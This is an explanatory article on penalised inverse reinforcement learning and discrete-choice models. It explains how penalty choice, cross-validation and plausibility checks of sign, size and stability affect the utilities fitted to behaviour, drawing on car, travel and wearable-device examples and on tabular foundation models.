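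The change is abrupt because doubling all the rewards doubles both parts of the objective. If a nonzero set of rewards does better than all zeros, scaling it up does better still, until a reward reaches Rmax. The size of the fitted rewards therefore depends on Rmax, which the analyst chose. The logit model has a similar threshold, which is 30 in the price-and-safety data, but its weights shrink to zero gradually. At λ = 29 the price weight is 0.04 and the safety weight is zero, so Ng and Russell's advice would be useless for estimating that person's utilities.

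Their rule doesn't use held-out prediction, and in the café example held-out prediction couldn't replace it. At λ = 1 the fit implies that the person dislikes the park and the library as strongly as they like the café. At λ = 2 it implies that they are indifferent to both. Both fits predict a visit to the café every day, so another year of observations wouldn't help to choose between them. The rule selects the simpler fit. A person who likes all three places, and the café most, would also visit the café every day.

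Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, give a formula for a λ at which the recovered reward is zero. Like the logit rule, it is based on slopes at zero. In practice they find the threshold by bisection. Their program solves the problem at the midpoint of a range of λ, keeps the lower half if the recovered reward is zero and the upper half otherwise, and repeats until the range is narrow. On a simulated 16 × 16 grid, with λ set to 2, the policy that was optimal for the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of the states. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, on a scale where 1 means they are exactly proportional and a random guess scores about 0.

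### A guarantee without λ

Ng and Russell assumed known transition probabilities, but an analyst usually has to estimate them. A reward that explains the behaviour under the estimated probabilities may then fail to explain it under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee against this for a modified version of the problem:

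minimise Σᵢ |Rᵢ| subject to V(a*, i) − V(a, i) ≥ 1 for every state i and every other action a

Requiring a lead of at least 1 rules out the all-zero reward, so there is no λ to choose. In the café example, the solution is a reward of 1 for the café and 0 for the other two places.

Besides producing zeros, the L1 norm limits how much estimation errors can change the leads. If each estimated coefficient that multiplies the rewards is off by at most ε, then each lead is off by at most ε times the sum of the absolute rewards. Komanduru and Honorio use this inequality in their proof, since estimation errors can disturb the reward with the smallest sum least. This is a good reason to use the L1 norm even if the true reward has no zeros.

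The guarantee requires a reward, with absolute values summing to 1, under which the observed action beats every alternative in every state by a margin of at least some β > 0. Every state must also be reachable from the starting state in one step with at least some minimum probability. With n states, k actions and at most d possible next states for any action, a sample of order (d²/β²) log(nk) is enough to make the observed policy optimal under the true probabilities, with whatever confidence the analyst specifies. If the largest achievable margin is exactly zero, because some alternative always ties with the observed action, no finite sample is enough.

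The constants in the bound are large. In one experiment with five states and five actions, γ was 0.1 and β about 0.0032, so the full bound requires at least 700 million samples for 95% confidence. When the experiments used enough data, the method recovered a reward under which the observed policy was optimal, given the true transition probabilities, in almost all of 30 random problems. Ng and Russell's programme and three other methods did so far less often. Neither the theorem nor the experiments address whether the recovered reward is the true one, and in the café example any number of other rewards would also make the observed policy optimal.

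### Correlated attributes

L1 penalties are least reliable when two attributes are correlated. If the attributes are identical in the data, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, and so does the L1 penalty when both weights are positive. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 therefore fit equally well and incur the same penalty. An L2 penalty favours equal weights, because splitting a weight equally between the two attributes halves the sum of squares. Zou and Hastie prove both results for linear regression. They add that when attributes are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to keep only one of the group, and which one it keeps can be arbitrary.

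Suppose a survey describes cars by their crash rating and their brakes. In 90 of 100 pairs, one car is better on both, and the person chooses it 63 times. In the other ten pairs, one car has the better crash rating and the other has the better brakes, and the person chooses the car with the better crash rating seven times. At λ = 1, the L1 fit gives crash rating a weight of 0.80 and brakes a weight of zero, as if the person ignored brakes. If the person had chosen the car with better brakes in four more of those ten pairs, the weights would be swapped, and the person would seem to ignore crash rating instead.

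Someone who cares equally about both features would effectively flip a coin in those ten pairs. If the other 90 choices stayed the same, one feature would get a weight of exactly zero about a third of the time.

The swap barely affects predictions. The two fits give identical probabilities in the 90 pairs where the features agree. For a person who cares equally about both features, the fits also have the same expected held-out log-likelihood, which is only about 1% worse than if the weight were divided equally. Yet a manufacturer would spend its whole safety budget on crash structure if it followed one fit, and on brakes if it followed the other.

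Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, show the same thing in real data. They used 150 variables from the 2011 American Housing Survey to predict the value of 51,808 owner-occupied homes. They divided the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each with the same λ. Every fit left out more than half the variables, but the ones it kept varied so much between groups that few stable patterns remained, even though the share of variation explained hardly changed. They held λ fixed so that differences in the choice of λ would not add to the instability, and note that repeating cross-validation in each group could have given similar results.

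In their main comparison, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variation in held-out home values, against 41.7% for ordinary regression. So the lasso can predict slightly better than a model that keeps every variable and still be a poor guide to which variables matter. An analyst can at least detect the problem by refitting on random subsets of the choices and counting how often the lasso keeps each attribute. Stability selection turns this check into a formal rule.

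### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net to keep the lasso's zeros without its arbitrary choices among correlated attributes. It uses both penalties at once:

ℓ(w) − λ₁ Σ |wₖ| − (λ₂/2) Σ wₖ²

The L1 penalty can still set weights to zero, and the L2 penalty tends to spread weight across similar attributes. For linear regression with standardised attributes, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between two weights of the same sign has an upper limit proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. This limit shrinks to zero as the attributes become identical.

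In the car survey, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10 give crash rating a weight of 0.45 and brakes a weight of 0.18. Reversing the ten conflicting pairs still swaps the weights, but each now moves by 0.27 instead of 0.80, and neither is zero. With λ₂ = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.04, so the improvement is slight. The fix works only if λ₂ is large enough, and the analyst now has to choose two penalty strengths.

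The stronger setting also shrinks the total weight on the two features from 0.80 to 0.63. Zou and Hastie call this double shrinkage, and in linear regression they correct for it by multiplying all the weights by 1 + λ₂. The correction can improve predictions, but it doesn't change any trade-off ratio.

The elastic net also removes a limit on how many attributes can have nonzero utilities. Zou and Hastie note that the lasso in linear regression keeps at most as many attributes as there are observations. A person who rated 12 products with 30 attributes could appear to care about at most 12 attributes because the questionnaire was short.

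### When people's values are sparse

An L1 penalty makes most sense when the analyst has reason to expect many true zeros. One of Ng and Russell's test problems, which The Gradient reproduces, has a reward in only one state, so a penalty that favours few nonzero rewards suits it. An analyst at a shopping site that records hundreds of details about each page, such as the typeface and the order of the photographs, can also reasonably assume that most of them don't matter to a given buyer.

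When a survey covers only a few attributes, chosen for their importance, a small weight is usually more believable than a zero. Some people ignore an attribute in a survey to save effort, and a zero may describe their answers accurately. But it would be a mistake to infer that they would also ignore it when spending their own money.

Sparsity also depends on how the analyst describes the options. A person who cares equally about crash rating and brakes has two nonzero weights if the survey lists those features separately, but only one if it lists overall safety and the difference between the two features. Mullainathan and Spiess use this in prediction by including broad categories alongside narrow ones, such as census regions alongside states, so that a penalised model can capture a broad pattern with a smaller penalty. A finding that someone cares about only three things therefore partly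 reflects the list of attributes. Before interpreting a zero, the analyst should check whether it remains after a reasonable change to that list.

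## What cross-validation selects, and how stable the choice is

In the price-and-safety data, the choice of λ determines whether safety seems to matter several times as much as price or not at all. With an L2 penalty, cross-validation on these 102 choices selects the weakest penalty tested. If the person had answered one safety question differently, cross-validation would have selected a penalty about two hundred times as strong.

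### What the score estimates

Cross-validation judges a fit by how well it would predict more choices like those in the data, and here 100 of every 102 concern price. Suppose the person takes the better option on some attribute with true probability p, and the model predicts q. Compared with knowing p, the model's expected extra loss on such a choice is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

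The average extra loss per choice is (100/102)·D_price + (2/102)·D_safety, so predictions about safety count a fiftieth as much as predictions about price.

A λ that predicts well can be a poor choice for someone who wants the trade-off ratio, because errors that add the same expected loss can change the ratio by very different amounts. Suppose the true weights are 1.39 for price and 1 for safety, so the ratio of safety to price is 0.72. Estimating the safety weight as 3.91, the value at λ = 0.01, adds 0.0096 to the expected loss per choice and raises the ratio to 2.8. Estimating the price weight as 1.05 instead, an error less than one-eighth as large, adds the same loss but raises the ratio only to 0.95.

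Prediction also measures strong preferences imprecisely. Raising a weight from 4 to 6 increases the predicted probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

The two aims coincide in some settings, such as linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised attributes. There, the extra squared error in prediction equals the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so the same λ is best for both. Choice data rarely meet these conditions, because some values are at stake far more often than others.

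### Leave-one-out on the price-and-safety data

In leave-one-out cross-validation, leaving out one of the 80 choices of the cheaper option gives a price record of 79–20, and leaving out one of the other 20 gives 80–19. Leaving out a safety choice gives a safety record of 1–0. For each record, the analyst solves the L2 equation for the weight and scores the prediction of the missing choice. The losses below are negative held-out log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

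| λ | Loss on 100 price choices | Loss on 2 safety choices | Total | Total if one safety choice is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.07 | 0.07 | 51.13 | 57.85 |
| 0.1 | 51.06 | 0.36 | 51.41 | 54.68 |
| 1 | 51.01 | 1.03 | 52.04 | 52.84 |
| 2 | 51.06 | 1.18 | 52.24 | 52.69 |
| 10 | 52.70 | 1.34 | 54.04 | 54.13 |

The analyst selects the smallest λ on the grid because it has the lowest total, but an even smaller λ would have a lower one. At λ = 0.001 the total is 51.08 and the safety weight, refitted to all the data, is 5.8. At λ = 0.0001 the weight is 7.8. The choice of grid therefore determines the safety weight.

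This happens because the two safety choices agree and the model predicts each from the other, so a more confident prediction always scores better. These two choices, out of 102, set the penalty for both weights, because the loss on the price choices varies by only 0.05 between λ = 0.01 and λ = 2.

An L1 penalty gives the same result. For λ below ½, the loss on the two safety choices is −2 log(1 − λ), which is smallest at λ = 0. The price choices alone would give λ = 0.6, but their effect is too small to outweigh this.

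If the person had taken the less safe option once, the two safety choices would contradict each other. The last column shows that λ = 2 would then have the lowest total of the five. The safety weight would fall from 3.91 to 0, because a 1–1 record gives a weight of zero at any λ. The price weight would also fall, from 1.39 to 1.24, even though the price choices are unchanged.

A reversal like this could easily happen. Someone indifferent to safety gives two matching answers half the time, and each time cross-validation produces an estimate of an extreme preference for or against safety. Someone whose true safety weight is 1 gives matching answers 61% of the time.

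Using ten random folds instead adds another source of instability. The two safety choices land in the same fold about 9% of the time. When they do, the fit to the other folds gives safety a weight of zero at every λ, so only the price choices affect which λ is selected. In the table they favour λ = 1, which gives a final safety weight of 0.67. Rerunning the same software on the same data with a new random seed could therefore change the safety weight from 3.91 to about 0.67.

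### Flat validation curves

Glickman recommends looking at the whole validation curve, which plots the held-out score against λ, and not just at its best point. If the curve is flat, many values of λ predict about equally well. A sharp peak means the data contain more information about how strong the penalty should be.

The price choices give a very flat curve. Moving from λ = 0.01 to λ = 1 raises the loss on each of the 80 choices of the cheaper option by 0.016 and lowers it on each of the other 20 by 0.068. These effects nearly cancel, so the total loss differs by only 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.34. The 100 price choices therefore provide almost no evidence about which penalty is better. Yet the ratio of safety to price in the fitted utilities falls from 2.8 to 0.52 over the same range.

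Part of the reason is that about 50 of the loss comes from randomness in the person's choices, which no penalty can remove. The choice of λ can change only the small remainder, so a difference that is a negligible share of the total loss can be a large share of what λ can affect.

Glickman also warns that very small or highly separated data sets may not contain enough information to choose a stable λ. And if an analyst selects λ from the data, the usual standard errors are calculated as if that value had been known in advance. He suggests a bootstrap, which means repeating the whole procedure, including the selection of λ, on many resamples of the data. That is good advice in general, but it wouldn't fix the problem with the safety weight. About 13% of the resamples would contain no safety choices, and none would contain a choice against safety, because the original data have none. Methods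 such as the one-standard-error rule, which accepts a slightly worse score in return for a stronger penalty, and empirical Bayes, which estimates the spread of the weights from the data, change how the analyst picks λ but can't supply the missing safety choices.

### Percentage correct and the size of the weights

If an analyst scores the folds by percentage correct instead, only the sign of u(A) − u(B) matters in a choice between two options. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change that sign. Weights of 1.39 and 3.91 therefore give the same predicted choices as weights of 0.0139 and 0.0391, even though the second pair describes someone who chooses almost at random.

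All the weights fitted in the leave-one-out example are positive, so every λ gets the same score, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which λ is selected.

The log-likelihood depends on the size of the weights. For a person who takes the cheaper option 80% of the time, the expected loss per price choice is 0.500 at the true weight. Halving the weight raises the loss to 0.544, and doubling it raises the loss to 0.615.

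Percentage correct can still help with trade-off ratios if some choices require giving up one attribute for another, because whether the model predicts a cheap car or a safe one depends on the ratio of the two weights. The price-and-safety data contain no such choices, so percentage correct can't be used to estimate the ratio either, beyond its sign.

### Holding out choices or people

Cross-validation tunes λ for the kind of prediction that the folds test. Glickman assigns individual baseball games to folds, so the selected λ suits games between teams that already have a record. To predict results for newcomers or rarely seen competitors, he suggests holding out every comparison that involves certain teams or players.

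The same distinction matters in surveys of many people. Suppose 30 people answer 20 questions each, and the model lets the price weight depend on 40 facts about each person, such as age and commuting distance. Together, those facts can identify every respondent. If the analyst holds out individual answers, each person's other answers stay in the fit. With a weak penalty, the model can then give each respondent what amounts to a personal price weight, which helps predict that person's held-out answers. But an analyst who uses the same fit to predict the choices of new people is treating the quirks of 30 respondents as general effects of age or distance.

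Holding out all of a person's answers at once tests the model on people it wasn't fitted to, and usually favours a stronger penalty. This is the right test for forecasting what a city's residents will choose, but not for learning the utilities of these 30 people, because the analyst also wants to learn their quirks.

### Why the lasso keeps irrelevant attributes

With an L1 penalty, λ also determines which attributes a person appears to care about at all. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved that the λ with the best expected predictions can select the wrong variables, however large the sample. Their proof covers linear regression with normally distributed variables that are all independent except for one pair, so only one variable helps to predict the outcome. The number of variables grows with the number of observations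 n, but no faster than some power of n. As n increases, the probability that the lasso with this λ selects the wrong set approaches 1, typically because it includes many irrelevant variables along with the right one.

A simplified version shows why. Take one attribute that matters and m that don't, all uncorrelated and standardised, and let the noise have a variance of 1. Each unpenalised weight then has a random error of about 1/√n. The lasso moves every weight toward zero by t/√n, where t is a rescaled λ, and stops at zero. If the true weight is large compared with its error, the expected extra squared error in prediction, multiplied by n, is

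1 + t² + m·E[(|Z| − t)₊²]

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The t² is the cost of shrinking the weight that matters. The last term is the cost of the irrelevant weights that survive. Setting the slope to zero gives

t = m·E[(|Z| − t)₊]

The right side is the average total size of the surviving irrelevant weights, in units of 1/√n. The best t is above zero, so this total must be too. The best-predicting penalty leaves some irrelevant attributes in the model, because a penalty strong enough to remove them all would shrink the real weight too much.

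With 10 irrelevant attributes, the best t is 1.18, and the lasso keeps 2.4 of them on average. It drops all 10 in about one sample in 15. With 100 irrelevant attributes, it keeps about five on average and drops them all in one sample in 200. More data wouldn't help, because n cancels out of the equation. To drop all 10 with 95% probability, t must rise to 2.8, which increases the extra prediction error from 3.4 to 8.9. A logit model with plenty of choices behaves approximately like this regression, so the same conflict between predicting well and dropping irrelevant attributes arises when the data are choices.

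Meinshausen and Bühlmann's λ is an ideal value that depends on the unknown truth. Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, proved that the cross-validated λ approaches this ideal as the data grow, and so has the same problem. They also extended the result to correlated variables and finite samples. Their upper bound on the probability of finding the right set shrinks as the number of candidate variables grows, though more slowly when the variables are strongly correlated. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it gives no usable figure for a survey with, say, six attributes. In simulations, they found the same problem with other algorithms and with non-normal data.

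The problem also predates the lasso. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof by Shao that leave-one-out cross-validation fails to identify the true model even when the analyst compares subsets of variables directly. Cross-validation succeeds with larger held-out sets, provided their share of the data approaches 100%. Fitting to a small part of the data makes the weights on needless variables noisier, so including those variables raises the test error more.

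Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved that a λ above the prediction-optimal value lets the lasso find the right variables, but only under further conditions. One of these limits how well the relevant attributes can jointly predict an irrelevant one. Suppose a buyer cares about a car's crash safety and its comfort, which are uncorrelated, and ignores a magazine's star rating, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each. One unit of weight on the star rating can stand in for 0.6 units on safety plus 0.6 on comfort. This swap reduces the penalised weight from 1.2 units to 1, so the lasso tends to keep the star rating. If the correlations were 0.4, one unit would replace only 0.8, and the problem would disappear. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) describe such conditions as strict in *lassopack*, a guide to their regression software.

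The estimated weights can still be accurate. In the example with ten irrelevant attributes, those that survive have weights of order 1/√n, which shrink towards zero as the data grow. Lyu and colleagues note that a model can estimate the weights well while getting the pattern of zeros completely wrong. The danger is in reporting which attributes survived, for example by telling a manufacturer that buyers care about the magazine's stars.

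### A planning horizon shorter than the true one

It is hard to check whether cross-validation finds the true setting in real data, because nobody knows what that setting is. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) ran simulations in which they knew the true setting, and used cross-validation to choose a discount factor γ rather than a penalty strength. The discount factor determines how much a simulated expert values later rewards, so a lower γ means a shorter planning horizon. Xu and colleagues argue that a lower γ also limits overfitting, because fewer patterns of behaviour can then be optimal for some reward.

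Xu and colleagues built four kinds of task on grids of 100 or 225 squares and generated ten environments of each kind. In two of the tasks, only a few goal squares had rewards, and in the other two, the rewards depended on coloured objects. The expert planned with γ = 0.99. For each data set, they drew 20 candidate values of γ below 0.99, fitted a reward at each using 80% of the expert's recorded actions, and derived the best policy for that reward. They then kept the candidate whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest of the remaining states. One of their two fitting methods was a version of Ng and Russell's linear programme, from which they removed the L1 penalty so that it would not obscure the effect of the horizon.

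In all four tasks and with every amount of data, the γ that best reproduced the expert's actions was below the true value. With limited data, the number of errors typically fell as γ rose, then climbed steeply. The cross-validated γ produced almost as few errors as a γ chosen using the expert's actions in every state, and clearly fewer than the true γ did. The other method, which measures the horizon in steps, gave similar results when the true horizon was 20 steps.

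Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the fitted policy loses, with one term that grows with the fitted γ and another that shrinks. The bound explains why an intermediate value could be best, but the experiments are much stronger evidence because the bound is too loose to predict which value is best. With a true γ of 0.99 and a fitted γ of 0.9, the shrinking term alone is 90 times the maximum reward per step, and no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward.

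Cross-validation therefore worked as intended but selected a false description of the expert. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.003% at γ = 0.9. If a student works for years toward a degree, a model with too short a horizon has to explain the effort by more immediate rewards, such as a love of revision. The model may predict next week's studying well, but its explanation is wrong. The experiments scored only actions, so they don't show how far the fitted rewards were from the true ones. Like percentage correct, this score can't detect errors in the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

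### Evaluators' preferences

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used cross-validation on real ratings, such as those from hotel guests who rate a stay on cleanliness, service and other criteria and also give it an overall score. They estimate how the separate ratings combine into the overall one, using a penalty of strength λ that pulls the fit toward a weighted sum of the criteria instead of toward zero. At λ = 0 the fit can be any function that never falls when a rating rises, and at λ = ∞ it is exactly a weighted sum. They fitted the model to three-quarters of the training data with each of 20 candidate values of λ and kept the value that best predicted the rest.

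| Data set | Evaluations | Selected λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, family trips | 371,185 | 0 |
| Tripadvisor, all trips in 2019 | 332,349 | 1/64 |
| Tripadvisor, couples | 302,894 | 1/256 |
| Tripadvisor, business trips | 197,031 | 1/512 |
| Conference peer reviews, 2026 | 75,859 | 0 |
| Conference peer reviews, 2023 | 13,212 | 1/16 |
| Robotics designs, all evaluators | 3,850 | 8 |
| Robotics designs, evaluators from outside the field | 3,042 | 0 |
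| Robotics designs, experts in one relevant field | 719 | 0.5 |
| Robotics designs, experts in both fields | 89 | ∞ |

Cross-validation selects a λ of zero or close to it for all the large data sets. The choice is much less stable for the robotics data, which come from a NASA design competition. Evaluators from outside the field provided 3,042 of the 3,850 evaluations, and cross-validation on those alone selected a λ of 0, the most flexible fit. Adding the other 808 evaluations moved λ to 8, close to a weighted sum. The prediction error probably varied little with λ, since on the full robotics data the selected fit and an exact weighted sum had the same error, 0.893. These values of λ are therefore not good evidence that the outsiders combine the criteria in a more complicated way than the experts.

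The 2026 reviews, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, are more convincing. For these reviews, λ = 0 was the best value, and the exact weighted sum had the worst held-out error of all the candidates. A weighted sum assumes that raising one criterion by a point adds the same amount to the overall rating whatever the other scores are. In the fitted function, it added about 0.4 when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4.

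When Kitch and Shah simulated evaluators who used an exact weighted sum, cross-validation selected the correct structure (λ = ∞) only 49% of the time, in samples of 50 to 1,000 ratings. The fits still estimated the evaluators' function about as accurately as ordinary linear regression did, so, as with the lasso, good estimates did not require the right structure.

Kitch and Shah's hotel results also show how noise can hide a real improvement. For all trips in 2019, the squared prediction error was 0.245 for linear regression and 0.217 for their flexible method, a reduction of about 12%. Most of that error was noise. When they subtracted the lowest error that any non-decreasing function could achieve on the test data, 0.041 remained for linear regression and 0.013 for their method, a reduction of 69%.

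### When prediction is the goal

The case for cross-validation is strong when the goal is forecasting. As Ahrens and colleagues explain, accepting some bias to reduce variance tends to improve predictions on new data, and cross-validation is used to find the balance that predicts best. In the example with one relevant and ten irrelevant attributes, the extra prediction error is 11 with no penalty and 3.4 at the best-predicting λ. The irrelevant attributes that remain in the model do little harm to the forecasts.

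Cross-validation also has general guarantees. Kitch and Shah apply a known theorem to show that the expected error of the cross-validated fit, measured against the true function, is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term proportional to the log of the number of candidates divided by the number of observations. Trying 20 values of λ instead of two therefore adds little to this bound when data are plentiful. Lyu and colleagues, despite their criticism, cite a proof that the cross-validated lasso achieves the best possible worst-case performance, in a technical sense, for both prediction and estimation.

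Even a large overestimate of the safety weight adds little to the expected loss if the forecasts cover the same mix of choices as the data. Suppose again that the true weights are 1.39 and 1, and a shop uses the safety estimate of 3.91. Over the next 102 choices, the error adds about 1 to an expected loss of 51. If the shop then starts a safety campaign and half of the next 102 choices are about safety, the same error adds about 25 to an expected loss of 55.

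## Testing whether fitted utilities are plausible

The shop can't tell from the held-out log-likelihood that its safety weight is almost four times the true value, so it has to look at the weights themselves.

Choice modellers routinely check whether fitted utilities are plausible. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance*, list the signs and sizes of the weights, and ratios such as the value of time, among the usual grounds for choosing a model. They also explain that fit alone can mislead because the log-likelihood depends only on the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Two models with similar scores can therefore spread the remaining probability over the other options in very different ways.

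In this section, a fitted utility counts as plausible if it passes checks of sign, size and stability that don't use its predictive score. These checks work best if the analyst writes them down before fitting.

### The sign of a weight

Let s be +1 for an attribute that people should like, such as safety, and −1 for one they should dislike, such as the amount they pay. The weight w passes if

s·w > 0

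A single fit can pass a plausibility test by luck, so it is better to refit the model to many resamples of the data and report the share of fits that pass.

This check often doesn't narrow the choice of λ. In the price-and-safety data, an L2 penalty leaves the safety weight positive at every λ. But a penalty can change a weight's sign when attributes are correlated. If the person in the survey of crash ratings and brakes had chosen the better crash rating in nine of the ten conflicting pairs, the weight on brakes would be −0.67 without a penalty and +0.07 with an L2 penalty of λ = 10.

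### Demand that falls as cost rises

In a linear logit model, the slope of an option's probability P with respect to its cost is w_cost·P(1 − P), so if the cost weight is negative, predicted demand falls as cost rises, at every price. A neural network instead passes the attributes through layers of simple functions with thousands of adjustable numbers. It has no single cost weight, so its predicted demand can fall over one range of prices and rise over another.

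An analyst can test such a model from its predictions alone. In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise the cost of one option by 1% of its observed range, rerun the model, and record whether the predicted probability of that option falls. The model's score is the share of held-out choices in which the probability falls.

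Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, write a similar score as

B = (1/N) Σ 1{ΔPₙ/Δcostₙ < ε}

Here N is the number of choices, ΔPₙ/Δcostₙ is the change in the option's probability per unit of extra cost, and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues call the score strong regularity when ε is slightly below zero, so that demand must fall as cost rises, and weak regularity when ε is slightly above zero, so that flat demand also passes. A model in which nobody reacts to cost scores 0 for strong regularity and 1 for weak.

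### Trade-off ratios of credible size

For travel, the ratio to check is usually the value of time:

value of time = (∂P/∂time) / (∂P/∂cost)

In a linear logit, the factor P(1 − P) cancels from the ratio of the time and cost slopes, leaving w_time/w_cost. For a neural network, the analyst estimates both slopes by making small changes to time and cost, and the ratio can differ between travellers.

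A credible range has to come from outside the data. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) took theirs for *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* from a review that put the value of time between 21% and 254% of the hourly wage. Using the average US wage of $27.16, they expected a value between about $6 and $70 an hour. One of their networks gave a median of about $27. Their survey was from Singapore, so a US wage is only a rough guide. The range also doesn't exclude much, because its top is twelve times its bottom.

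Estimates for a particular place and mode give narrower ranges. *A pooled RP/SP mode, route and destination choice model* (2019) puts the median among Austrian workers at 12.3 euros an hour for car travel and 8.1 for public transport. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026), a workshop paper that the same team wrote before the 2026 paper, uses published ranges of 50–100 francs an hour for Swiss intercity travel and £5–20 an hour for London commuting.

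The workshop paper also shows why the range should be fixed in advance. Its logit model valued time on London public transport at £1.76 an hour, well below the range, but the paper accepted the figure as consistent with research on short urban trips. In the later paper, a logit model fitted to data from the same source gives £19.8 an hour for public transport and £39.0 for driving. An analyst who can justify both £1.76 and £39.0 after seeing them isn't really testing whether the values are a plausible size.

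### Stability under resampling and refitting

The bootstrap that Glickman recommends, with λ chosen again on each resample, also checks stability. If each person answered several questions, the analyst should resample people rather than answers. After a few hundred repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the trade-off ratios shows how much the ratio depends on which choices were sampled.

Neural networks need a further check, because training starts from random weights and can produce different fits from the same data. A logit model has a single best fit, so refitting it to the same data gives the same result.

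Wang, Wang and Zhao fitted neural networks to 8,418 choices among five ways to travel. They tried 100 random combinations of settings, including L1 and L2 penalty strengths, and kept the combination that predicted best on validation data. They then trained a network with those settings 100 times on the same choices. Three of the runs predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of new choices correctly, but they implied very different reactions to cost. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost of driving rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability started to rise once the cost passed $25, where the survey had few observations. Across the 100 runs, the estimated value of time varied widely and was sometimes negative.

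The forecasts of market share were much steadier. The predicted share of driving averaged 46.9% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a planner who checked only the forecast shares would have seen little sign of a problem. Averaging the 100 demand curves removed most of the odd shapes, but the average curve still implied that fewer people would take public transport as the cost of driving rose above $20.

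Stability alone is a poor guide to λ, because a weight that the penalty has shrunk almost to zero changes little when the choices change. Reversing one of the two safety choices lowers the safety weight by 3.91 at λ = 0.01 but by only 0.10 at λ = 10, so the weight looks most stable under the strongest penalty.

Resampling also misses errors that every resample shares. The £19.8 value of time for London public transport varied by only about £0.30 across ten resamples. Using about an eighth of the data, as the workshop paper did, would raise that variation to a little under £1. The £18 gap between the two estimates must therefore come mostly from some other difference in how the team set up or fitted the models.

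### Accurate forecasts with the wrong signs

Tabular foundation models are a hard case for these checks. Developers train such a model in advance on a huge collection of tables, most of them synthetic. It can then predict further choices from a new table of past choices without being fitted to it. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) adapted one called TabPFN to records of yoghurt purchases. The adapted model achieved a better held-out log-likelihood than hierarchical Bayes, the standard method in marketing, which shrinks each shopper's weights toward the population average. Liu and Zhang nevertheless consider classical choice models essential for interpreting preferences and for working out what would happen if prices changed.

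Wang and colleagues tested TabPFN and a similar model, Mitra, against a logit on three data sets. The first contains 10,719 answers from a survey about intercity travel in Switzerland, in which people chose between rail, car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro. The second contains 81,086 real trips in London. The third contains 6,362 choices that 728 people made between internet-connected wearable devices, which differed in price, functions and security label. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

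| Data | Logit | Mitra | TabPFN | Logit, new people | Mitra, new people | TabPFN, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 63.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| London trips | 70.8 | 74.2 | – | 71.7 | 73.8 | – |
| Wearable devices | 62.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |

The London data were too large for TabPFN, and the wearables test always used new people. In the Swiss survey, where each person answered nine questions, Mitra's 14-point lead fell to 5 points when the test used new respondents, so much of the lead came from having seen other answers by the same people. The foundation models still predicted better in every comparison. They also had better log-likelihoods. On the wearables data, the average loss per choice was 0.793 for Mitra and 0.796 for TabPFN, compared with 0.866 for the logit. An analyst who selected a model by held-out prediction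 would have chosen a foundation model every time.

On the wearables data, Mitra and TabPFN both failed the demand check. Raising a device's price lowered its predicted probability of being chosen in only 45.6% of cases with Mitra and 40.8% with TabPFN. TabPFN also implied that people would need to be paid $10.5 to accept extra functions and $8.8 to accept the security label, whereas the logit implied that they would pay $42.3 and $15.1 for them.

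The exact size of TabPFN's figures warrants some caution because they come from changing the label by 1% of its range, whereas a real device either has the label or doesn't. For Mitra, this change was too small to register properly. When the team switched the attributes fully on or off instead, Mitra's estimates ranged from −$0.13 to +$0.59, which is close to indifference.

The errors also affect forecasts of a price change. For a 10% increase in the price of the first device in each set, the logit predicted that the device's market share would fall by 4.8 percentage points, while TabPFN predicted that it would rise by 4.4. In 4 of the 14 cases that Wang and colleagues tried, a foundation model predicted that a price rise would attract customers.

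The workshop paper suggests that these failures arise when wealthier people take more expensive trips, because a flexible model can then learn to associate a high cost with a high probability of travelling that way. This helps it predict who takes which trip but not how anyone would respond to a new fare. That explanation fits the London trips better than the wearables survey, where researchers chose the prices. TabPFN's results on the Swiss data, however, were mostly plausible. Its demand fell as cost rose in 96.4% of cases, and its median value of time was 72.5 francs an hour, within the published range.

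### Adding a correction to the logit

Wang and colleagues wanted to combine the foundation model's accuracy with the logit's sensible responses. They defined the utility of option k as

V_k = w·x_k + g_k(q)

Here x_k lists the option's attributes, w holds the ordinary utility weights, and q holds the probabilities the foundation model predicted for that choice. The correction g is a small neural network. The team first fitted the logit weights with g set to zero and the cost weight constrained to be negative. They then froze the weights and trained only g.

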